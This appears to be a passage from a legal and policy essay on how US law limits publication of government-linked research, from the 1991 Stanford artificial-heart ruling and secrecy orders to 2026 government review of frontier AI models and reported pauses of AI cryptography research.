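In 1990 Stanford University lost a government contract to study an artificial heart because it would not let an official decide when its researchers could publish early results. Stanford sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to award it the contract without that condition. The ruling gives some protection to researchers who take government money, but researchers have much less protection if they accept access to government secrets. This matters to AI companies because officials now test some of their models in classified settings.

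### The artificial heart contract

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal agency, announced that it would pay two academic institutions about $1.5 million each for a five-year project. Philip Oyer, a Stanford heart surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, applied on the university's behalf. The contract contained a confidentiality clause, which Judge Harold Greene describes in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). It covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that might mislead people and so threaten public health, and findings that might have "adverse effects" on the public or the agency. The procedure had three steps:

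1. The researchers had to give the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, 45 days' notice before publishing such findings.
2. If the officer objected, they could file a written claim, and the officer had another 60 days to decide it.
3. The decision was final unless they went to court.

Stanford signed on condition that the two sides resolve its objections, including its objection to this clause. They failed to agree, and the agency withdrew the contract at the end of August 1990. A week later the agency chose St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection.

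Greene ruled for Stanford on September 26, 1991, calling the clause a prior restraint. The government conceded that it could not impose a clause like it on scientists it did not pay, so the dispute was over how much more it could restrict those it did pay. The concession fits the example preprint, whose authors have taken no government money.

### When the government may attach conditions to its money

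Four months earlier, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a rule that stopped staff at federally funded family planning projects from discussing abortion with patients. An organisation that took the money could still discuss abortion through a separate programme. The government argued that *Rust* also allowed the publication limits in Stanford's contract.

Greene disagreed because the clause bound the researchers themselves, so Oyer could not discuss the findings even on his own time or with private money. Greene added that only an intrusive inquiry into Oyer's thoughts could show whether a remark came from the project or from his long experience.

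Greene's other reason was that in *Rust* the Supreme Court had treated universities as a traditional home of free expression, where conditions on funding must not be vague or too broad. Under the contract's clause, it was unclear who would decide that a finding was validated, how likely a threat to health had to be, or whether embarrassment counted as an adverse effect on the agency. The contracting officer was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. Greene thought a prudent researcher would publish nothing the officer had not approved.

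The second reason, a university's special status, is more convincing than the first. The clause covered findings from a study the government was paying for, so the government could argue that it had bought those results and could decide when to publish them. To reject that argument, Greene had to treat a limit on the project's findings as a limit on everything Oyer knew about artificial hearts. A company could not claim a university's special status, so it would have to rely more on the first reason. Greene was also a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts.

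The Supreme Court stated the general test more clearly two decades later, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV/AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. A separate ban on spending the money to promote prostitution already protected the programme. The required policy went further, because a group could not profess one belief while spending federal money and the opposite belief on its own time.

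Roberts also wrote that someone who dislikes a funding condition should normally refuse the money. He admitted the line was "hardly clear", since officials can describe almost any condition as part of the programme.

If an agency pays an AI laboratory to test whether a training method helps models detect malicious software, it could lawfully require the laboratory to keep the agency's test data secret. It could probably also delay a report on the funded tests for 60 days, if the contract gave clear reasons for the delay. Requiring the laboratory to submit every paper on training methods for the next five years would probably be unlawful, because the requirement would cover work the agency had not paid for.

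In a 2020 follow-up to the HIV/AIDS case, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliated with American groups. So a foreign university could not use the 2013 ruling to challenge a condition on its own share of the money, though its American co-authors could still assert their own rights.

### Directive 189: classify research or leave it open

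Government policy has often given university scientists more freedom than the Constitution requires. On September 21, 1985, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The directive defines fundamental research much as the export rules do, by whether scientists ordinarily publish the results, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

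*Controls on Sensitive Research* quotes the directive as saying that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the only mechanism is classification. Agencies are supposed to consider classification before they award a grant, so that researchers know the terms when they accept.

The policy was weaker than many academics first thought. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive also allows restrictions on unclassified research where a statute provides for them, which leaves room for export controls. Because it is only a presidential policy, another president could revoke it. But later administrations reaffirmed it, and universities still cite it when they negotiate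 contracts.

### How unclassified research lost some of its freedom

In February 2002 the Defense Department drafted a rule requiring its approval before researchers discussed or published the results of any unclassified research it sponsored. It withdrew the draft after academics objected, according to Hogan Lovells (2003).

A standard clause in defence contracts now has much the same effect on many projects. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), part of the department's purchasing rules, a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract or a related programme unless one of these exceptions applies:

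- The contracting officer has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information".

A contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release and must put a similar clause in its subcontracts. The contractor may not release information until an official approves the release or declares the work fundamental research, whereas Directive 189 leaves research open unless an official classifies it.

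The last exception is easy to lose when a project involves controlled unclassified information. This is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Covered defense information is largely the military version. If a laboratory accepts one such dataset for a project, the whole project may no longer qualify as fundamental research. The laboratory could ask the department to put the sensitive work in a separate contract.

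In July 2026 the Department of War (2026) reduced the paperwork for contractors who handle covered defense information by suspending the next phase of its cybersecurity certification programme. It kept the baseline security rules for that information, so the research is no more open than before.

In biology, funding conditions can control experiments as well as papers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly meaning experiments that could make a germ more harmful to people. He also told them to require life-science grant recipients to certify that they take no part in certain dangerous research abroad. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

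That certification can extend to work the government did not pay for, so it raises the problem Roberts identified in 2013. The government would argue that running an experiment is conduct, which it can restrict more easily than a group's opinions or a scientist's paper. Funding conditions do not bind researchers who take no federal money. Trump also asked officials for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for legislation where they lacked authority.

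An institution can refuse a contract that limits publication, and some universities do so as a rule. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* generally bars contracts that restrain its freedom to disclose research results. This policy protects Stanford's researchers, but it may have little effect on the government's terms if another institution will accept them, as St. Louis University did. A company that lets an official veto its papers may lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls.

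### Why a security clearance changes the result

In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him by six votes to three and ordered him to give the government all his profits. He had signed an agreement to submit his writing, and the majority thought the CIA could not protect its sources if each former officer decided alone what was safe to print.

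Snepp's consent explains only part of the difference from the heart case. If Stanford had signed the contract without reservations, it would also have consented, but Greene's objections to the clause would have been just as serious. The larger difference is that Snepp's job gave him access to government secrets, which Oyer's research funding did not. In a footnote, the Supreme Court suggested that the CIA could have imposed reasonable limits on its employees' speech even without a written agreement.

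People who receive a clearance today sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, SF 312, which the Department of Defense (1989) reprinted in a pamphlet with questions and answers. The agreement normally binds them for life. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check before disclosing it. People with access to intelligence sources and methods sign a further agreement to submit related writing for prepublication review, and agencies such as the CIA have their own broader requirements.

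In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the CIA's review of a former officer's article but wrote that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. An author may therefore have to submit a harmless paper for review, but the reviewer may not delete a passage just because it is embarrassing.

Five former officials challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines*. One of them, Timothy Edgar, had worked on privacy for the director of national intelligence. The five complained of vague rules about what to submit, arbitrary deletions and long delays, including one review that took eleven months. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, ruled against them. As in *Snepp*, the court asked only whether the restrictions were reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear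 the case in 2022.

Judges have reviewed licensing rules much more strictly when the rules apply to people who never had access to secrets. In *Bernstein*, the judges required encryption licensing to have a firm deadline and quick court review. Authors who held clearances can't count on either protection, even decades after leaving the government.

The government has more trouble stopping a text that has already circulated. In June 2020 a federal judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, because copies had already reached booksellers and newsrooms around the world, although the judge thought Bolton had probably published before the government finished reviewing it. The government could still pursue Bolton's earnings, but a research preprint usually earns nothing. Researchers would have more reason to fear losing their clearances or, if the preprint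 revealed classified information, being prosecuted.

### What companies have agreed to in model tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House also pressed Meta to sign a testing agreement that June.

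NIST did not disclose who decides whether anyone may publish the results. Both sides would have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, since the company would want to protect its trade secrets and the government its test methods. But a clause covering "findings related to the evaluation" could also restrict the company's own research on the same model, and outsiders cannot check whether the agreements contain such a clause.

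Officials have more freedom with open models, since anyone can download and test them. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the developer's permission.

The UK AI Security Institute has been a little more open. In early 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related details. That May it reported results for five unnamed models, and later that year it and its American counterpart published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British government has also published legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with both companies. The memoranda do not settle who controls the results of a particular test, because the detailed testing terms are separate and mostly confidential.

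### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a review for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other "trusted partners". The public release may come even later, because those partners get early access.

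The order makes this access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", along with protections for intellectual property and against insider threats. In context, these terms seem meant mainly to reassure companies that officials will not leak their models. The administration could still write them to bind the companies as well as the government.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official says the administration will not share material with everyone merely because it is unclassified. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed a draft on August 4, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook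 private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, under leaked terms, the framework leaves out open models and requires a company to limit its own employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and log who uses it. The access limit does not mention publication, but it could delay a paper by a month if the team needs the model for a final experiment.

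Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it widely in July after officials approved. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system involuntary licensing in practice.

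The critics have a good case about closed models from the largest companies, which had just seen Anthropic's products go offline. But the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed it without invoking a statute, which the order does not do. The order gives officials no power over research papers, and a laboratory that declines the review has not agreed to any limit on what it publishes.

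A company that signs under pressure has a less certain legal position. The government would compare it to Snepp, who signed and then received secrets. The company could answer that the government may not make a benefit conditional on control over unrelated speech, and that an unwritten threat to block its next product made refusal unrealistic. This answer would be strongest against a clause covering the company's independent research and weakest against a promise to keep the government's classified test questions secret.

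### Two engineers with clearances

Suppose the laboratory behind the example preprint lends two engineers with clearances to a classified test, where they learn that models trained with a certain kind of feedback are unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Six months later, a separate team at the laboratory, all without clearances, finds the same effect in its own experiments and writes a paper about it with the foreign co-author.

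The team has received no secrets and signed no secrecy agreement. The government does not own the team's finding, so officials cannot classify it just because it matches something in their files, even if the laboratory has become a defence contractor. The team may publish unless the laboratory has promised the government control over related research.

The engineers may not write the same paper without asking. If one of them is a co-author, suggests an experiment or corrects a draft, the government can argue that the classified test shaped the result. The team could therefore be free to publish a sentence that the engineer may not. The engineer also can't warn the team about the overlap, since that would reveal what the test found.

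In the heart case, it was hard to trace what Oyer had learned from the project, and Greene counted that against the government. An engineer with a clearance has promised to check doubtful material before disclosing it, so the same difficulty is a reason for the engineer to submit the draft.

A reviewer who recognised the result would also face an awkward choice, because asking the laboratory to delete the passage would confirm that the government had found the same thing, while approving the paper would make the secret public. The reviewer might prefer to ask for a voluntary delay without giving a reason, but the team could refuse.

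The laboratory can avoid much of this trouble by taking some precautions before the test begins:

- It can lend engineers who do not work on the research in question, and keep them away from related papers afterwards.
- It can date and store the team's plans, code and early results, so that it can later prove where the idea came from.
- It can insist on a contract term that limits review to classified information the government supplied, sets a deadline and leaves independent results alone.
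- If an engineer does contribute to a paper, it can hold back drafts from the foreign co-author until the review is complete.

Separation is harder in a small laboratory, where the two engineers may be the only people who understand the subject. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most staff at AI laboratories have no clearance. Managers therefore could not tell the rest of the team which topics the test had covered. The government's proposals to give clearances to people who work on cryptography would put more researchers in the engineers' position.

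## The NSA and code-breaking research, 1977–1981 and 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. It has no general power over cryptographers it doesn't employ, but it has sometimes tried to slow their work. In the late 1970s, it clashed with university researchers and a few inventors in Seattle. In 2026, the dispute was with AI companies whose unreleased models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. By most accounts, the companies voluntarily agreed to the pause the agency requested.

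### The letter of 1977

In July 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, received a letter from Joseph Meyer, one of its members. He warned that cryptographers who spoke at international meetings or mailed papers abroad might be breaking the State Department's arms export rules, which treated encryption as a munition. Meyer wrote from his home address, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

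The letter worked for a while, whoever was behind it. Three MIT researchers who had just invented RSA, an encryption method that still protects much web traffic, had offered their paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope. They stopped mailing copies for several months while lawyers considered the risk. At Stanford, Martin Hellman presented two papers in his students' place because the university's lawyer was more confident of defending a professor than a student.

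The government prosecuted nobody, and its own lawyers doubted that it could. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing their own cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1980 the State Department announced that it did not intend its rules to cover scientific papers, but a little over a decade later it told Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence for one.

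### Two secrecy orders

Patent law gave officials a firmer basis for restricting research. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and in April 1978 he received an order to keep it secret. The National Science Foundation had funded his work, which was not classified. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the patent office withdrew the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a mistake.

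The same month, Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received an order covering their Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. They had developed it with their own money and hoped to sell it to the public. They went to the press and Congress, and the patent office withdrew the order in October.

Publicity ended the order in both cases, and no court ruled on either. An inventor without a chancellor's support or a story that interested reporters might have waited much longer for the order to be lifted.

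### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

Both orders rested on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the procedure for a private invention is:

1. The commissioner of patents reads an application and thinks that publishing it might harm national security.
2. The commissioner shows it to the defence agencies, which include the Defense Department and any other agency the president names. Everyone who reads it signs an acknowledgment.
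3. If the head of one of these agencies thinks that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent.

If the government has a property interest in the invention, an agency head only has to think that disclosure "might" do harm, and the commissioner must issue the order.

The agency therefore makes the decision and the patent office carries it out. No judge has to approve the order, and the inventor's appeal goes to the secretary of commerce. An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders issued during a war or a national emergency last until some months after it ends. Because dozens of emergencies are in force, a literal reading of this rule could make every order permanent, but the patent office still renews orders every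 year.

Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention it covers faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The patent office may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim against the government.

An inventor who obeys a secrecy order can ask the agency for compensation, but only after the patent office confirms that it would otherwise grant the patent. If the inventor and the agency can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The inventor would have to prove how much the invention might have earned if people had been able to buy it.

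A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists three types of secrecy order. The mildest bars export but lets the inventor disclose the invention for ordinary business within the United States. The strictest requires secure storage and forbids all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A later talk, *Your patent sucks*, puts the number at 6,543. Nobody outside the government knows how many of these cover private inventions, because the patent office reports only each year's new orders on private inventions, which it calls "John Doe" orders. From October 2019 to September 2024, 76 of the 674 new orders were John Doe orders. In the last of those years, the patent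 office imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and none of them covered a private inventor. *Your patent sucks* reports 18 John Doe orders for the following year.

The Federation of American Scientists (2018) notes that officials do not publish their current criteria, and it calls John Doe orders constitutionally suspect. The Federation (2013) had earlier written that inventors could challenge these orders as prior restraints, but that nobody seemed to have tried.

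The government's best defence would be that inventors who ask it for a valuable monopoly can expect conditions. That would justify refusing the patent, but it is much harder to see why applying for one should let the government bar inventors from discussing their own work, as the order does. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the HIV/AIDS funding case. The statute also falls far short of the Pentagon Papers standard, because an order can rest on an official's opinion and the harm need not be immediate.

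### Why the Act stops at the patent office

A secrecy order starts with a patent application, so a researcher who never applies can't receive one. The commissioner has no power to search university servers, and the order covers the invention "disclosed" in a particular application. Someone who independently invents the same thing and publishes it without knowing of an order commits no crime.

Even a secrecy order can come too late to keep research secret. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office ordered the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues to keep secret a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already presented it at conferences. The order would have required them to warn Americans who had seen the work not to share it. The patent office withdrew the order within days.

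The laboratory behind the example preprint can avoid the Act by posting its paper before applying for a patent. US law then gives it a year to apply. But in Europe and many other places an inventor must file before publishing, so a company that wants foreign patents usually applies first, which gives officials a chance to impose secrecy before the paper is public. Filing abroad does not avoid the Act, because an inventor needs a licence to seek a foreign patent on an American invention within six months of the US application. Filing abroad without ever applying in the US forfeits the US patent and risks the same criminal penalty.

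The Act is almost useless for restricting code-breaking research because it works through patent applications. A company that discovers a flaw in a widely used cipher has no product to protect and little reason to patent the flaw. The NSA requested only two of the 674 new secrecy orders.

### Review by consent, 1981

Inman wanted a way to see papers before publication and knew that patent law would not provide it. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send cryptography manuscripts to the NSA. The agency could ask an author to change, delay or withhold a paper, and would have to explain why as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, a small committee would advise both, but the author could publish regardless.

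Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He argued that restraints would damage research that businesses and private citizens needed for their own security, and that the NSA had not shown that open work did any harm. Some cryptographers sent in their papers, while others ignored the scheme, which carried no legal risk.

The scheme was lawful because authors could refuse. It covered only publication and left researchers free to investigate what they liked, whereas the 2026 requests also concerned the research itself.

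### What the companies and governments have confirmed

On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which consists of newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the main passage of the warning.

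The NSA has authority over those systems, which handle military, intelligence and classified information. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a January 1 deadline under the agency's existing standards was already close. Officials said there was no immediate threat, and the warning contained no instruction to stop research.

That day eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone else to move. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that officials had briefed the company on something serious but that it could not yet share the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography was at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card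 payments.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre independently supported the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, though not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that the warning came from weaknesses their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on November 30. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely about "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and were strengthening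 the safeguards that keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

The statement does not mention a pause.

### What anonymous sources add

VandeHei reports that the talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's model-testing centre that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials reportedly worried that China could steal the work from the companies, which largely oversee their own security.

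According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), *The Information* reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics relevant to cryptography, and *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

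Reuters added Google on December 6. In its story, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had come to a standstill in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. (Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, gives the October date to OpenAI, apparently by mistake.)

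The pause is fairly well supported, since several newsrooms reported it and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming it. On a podcast released on December 6, he said the government had rightly decided that it should determine "who sees what when" in this field. It is less certain how complete the pause was. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, and Anthropic published its lattice papers during its supposed halt, so either the halt did not cover that work or the company had finished it earlier.

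VandeHei also claims that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA's scrutiny resembles a secret regulatory regime. He names no models and cites no documents. If he is right, the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June is stricter in practice than its written terms.

### What authority the proposed rules would need

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies proposals that would:

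- require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- give the agency a first look at significant findings in AI code-breaking
- limit what commercial customers can do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. An advisory or a contract term needs far less legal authority than a binding rule.

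A security clearance is permission to see the government's secrets, and a company's self-funded finding is not one of them because it does not meet the ownership requirement in the classification order. The government would need a new statute to bar Americans without clearances from private mathematical research. It could more easily restrict foreign employees, because some technology for defeating encryption is already on the Commerce Department's control list, and explaining it to a foreign colleague can require an export licence.

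The companies may have made it easier to restrict this research by law, because voluntary secrecy can lead to legal restrictions without a new rule. A company that agrees to keep its code-breaking methods secret loses the fundamental research exclusion for them, and it may then need licences for some of its own staff.

One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. The government lacks that power over purely private work. But if a small team works under an NSA contract or builds on secrets the agency supplies, the government could claim that it owns or controls the results. The arrangement described by *The New York Times* might create the connection to the government that classification requires.

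Making companies report findings is easier to justify than making them stop. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on powerful models and their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a new one might rest on the same Act. If a company could publish a few days after reporting to the NSA, even over the NSA's objection, a court would probably treat the rule as a reporting duty. If the company had to wait for approval, the rule would require a licence to publish and would need the safeguards that the encryption licences lacked in *Bernstein*.

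OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to let customers use their models to attack ciphers, just as they refuse other uses. No general statute lets an agency order them to refuse this use to customers inside the United States. For foreign customers, the Commerce Department might send another letter like the one of June 2026. That would again raise the unsettled question of whether using a hosted model is an export.

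A ban on the research itself would be easier to defend than a ban on papers, but only to the extent that it regulated conduct. Using a data centre's chips to search for attacks looks like conduct, while working on the same problem with a pencil is mostly thinking and writing. A law that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would therefore be easier to defend than one that restricted a branch of mathematics, though Congress would still have to pass it.

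### When a request becomes a threat

Without such a law, the NSA can still ask researchers not to publish. Officials may argue, warn and appeal to patriotism, but they may not threaten people with punishment to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had run an informal system of censorship, even though it could not ban or seize any book. The commission wrote to distributors listing titles it considered objectionable for young readers, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It also gave the lists to the police, and an officer usually visited to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

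The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that her office would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. They looked at four things, none of them decisive alone:

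- the official's words and tone
- whether the official had regulatory power over the listener
- whether the listener took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

The NSA's requests are hard to judge by this test because nobody has published them. The agency can't fine an AI company or revoke its licence, which counts against coercion. But the companies had recently seen, in the June order against Anthropic, what other officials could do. If an NSA official mentioned Anthropic's next release while asking for a pause, a judge would have good reason to treat the request as a threat. Altman's approval suggests that OpenAI, at least, might say it was persuaded, though an executive who needs official goodwill for the company's next model also has other reasons to say so.

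Anyone who sues faces further difficulties. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so they apply more clearly to a request not to publish than to a request not to run an experiment. A researcher or customer who objects to a company's decision would also have to prove that official pressure caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had disappeared lost because they couldn't prove this, as the platforms had their own reasons for removing the posts. AI companies also have their own reasons to withhold an attack on the world's encryption. Finally, courts rarely award damages against federal officials for violating the First Amendment, so a successful plaintiff could expect little more than an order for the officials to stop.

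Suppose an NSA official calls the laboratory that produced the example preprint and asks it to hold the paper for 90 days. The laboratory can refuse, as authors could in 1981. If the official adds that a refusal would be noted when the company next applied for an export licence, the request starts to resemble Vullo's conversation with Lloyd's. The foreign co-author may be harder to persuade, and an appeal to American security might not help.

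### What 18 U.S.C. 798 punishes

One criminal statute deals with codes directly. Congress wrote 18 U.S.C. 798 in the early 1950s to protect the government's code work, and it punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully publishes certain classified information or passes it to an unauthorised person. The information must concern one of these subjects:

- a code, cipher or cryptographic system of the United States or a foreign government
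- equipment used for cryptography or for intercepting communications
- the interception of communications by the United States or a foreign government
- the content that such interception produced

The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant meant to harm the country. The section expressly covers publishing, and in the Pentagon Papers case Justice White cited it as a law under which newspapers might face prosecution.

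18 U.S.C. § 798 applies only to classified information, which it defines as information that a US agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for reasons of national security. The definition does not mention who owns the information. An ambitious prosecutor could argue that publishing a company's discovery becomes a crime once the NSA designates it. The prosecutor could also argue that a flaw in RSA concerns a cipher "of the United States" because federal agencies use RSA.

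The argument should fail. Officials get their power to classify from the president's order, which excludes purely private findings, and a court would hesitate to let an agency create a crime by classifying an outsider's mathematics. But no court seems to have decided the point, and few researchers would want to test it. The risk is much more concrete for employees who work with the NSA. If an official tells them which military radios still depend on a weak cipher, the section would clearly cover repeating it. The section does not cover the example preprint, because it describes a way of training models and reveals nothing about any government's codes.

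### Whether the work should stop

Supporters of restriction have two strong arguments. The first is the risk of theft, since a mathematical attack may fit in a short file and a rival who steals it needs only computing power to use it. The second is that replacing weak encryption takes time. OpenAI and Anthropic are hurrying to replace it in their own systems, but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, banks and makers of industrial equipment will surely take longer.

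The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages they have already recorded. Only a delay in finding or spreading the attack can keep those messages secret until their contents no longer matter.

Altman accepts that the state should take the lead on code-breaking research. He called it a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest. He could therefore still oppose similar control over other research.

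Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do what Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. A government does not need a permanent monopoly, though, if a delay of a few months gives banks time to replace their systems. Even that much delay is uncertain. According to Reuters' sources, the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, most of the lead would already be gone if Chinese laboratories were working on the same problem.

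The joint statement itself contains good evidence for rediscovery, since two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. In an older example from cryptography, mathematicians at Britain's code-breaking agency invented the main ideas behind public-key encryption, including a version of RSA, in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics in California and Massachusetts rediscovered them within a few years, and Britain did not reveal its work until 1997.

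In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes between limiting disclosure and slowing discovery, which the reported requests combined. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use. She opposes slowing discovery itself because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction does not depend on that interest. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement while reportedly observing a pause of the kind she opposes.

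Restrictions on staff would also weaken the research those restrictions are meant to protect. American AI companies employ cryptographers from around the world. Under a clearance rule, the companies would have to win exemptions for these employees or move them to other work, and some of these employees could take what they know to a competitor abroad.

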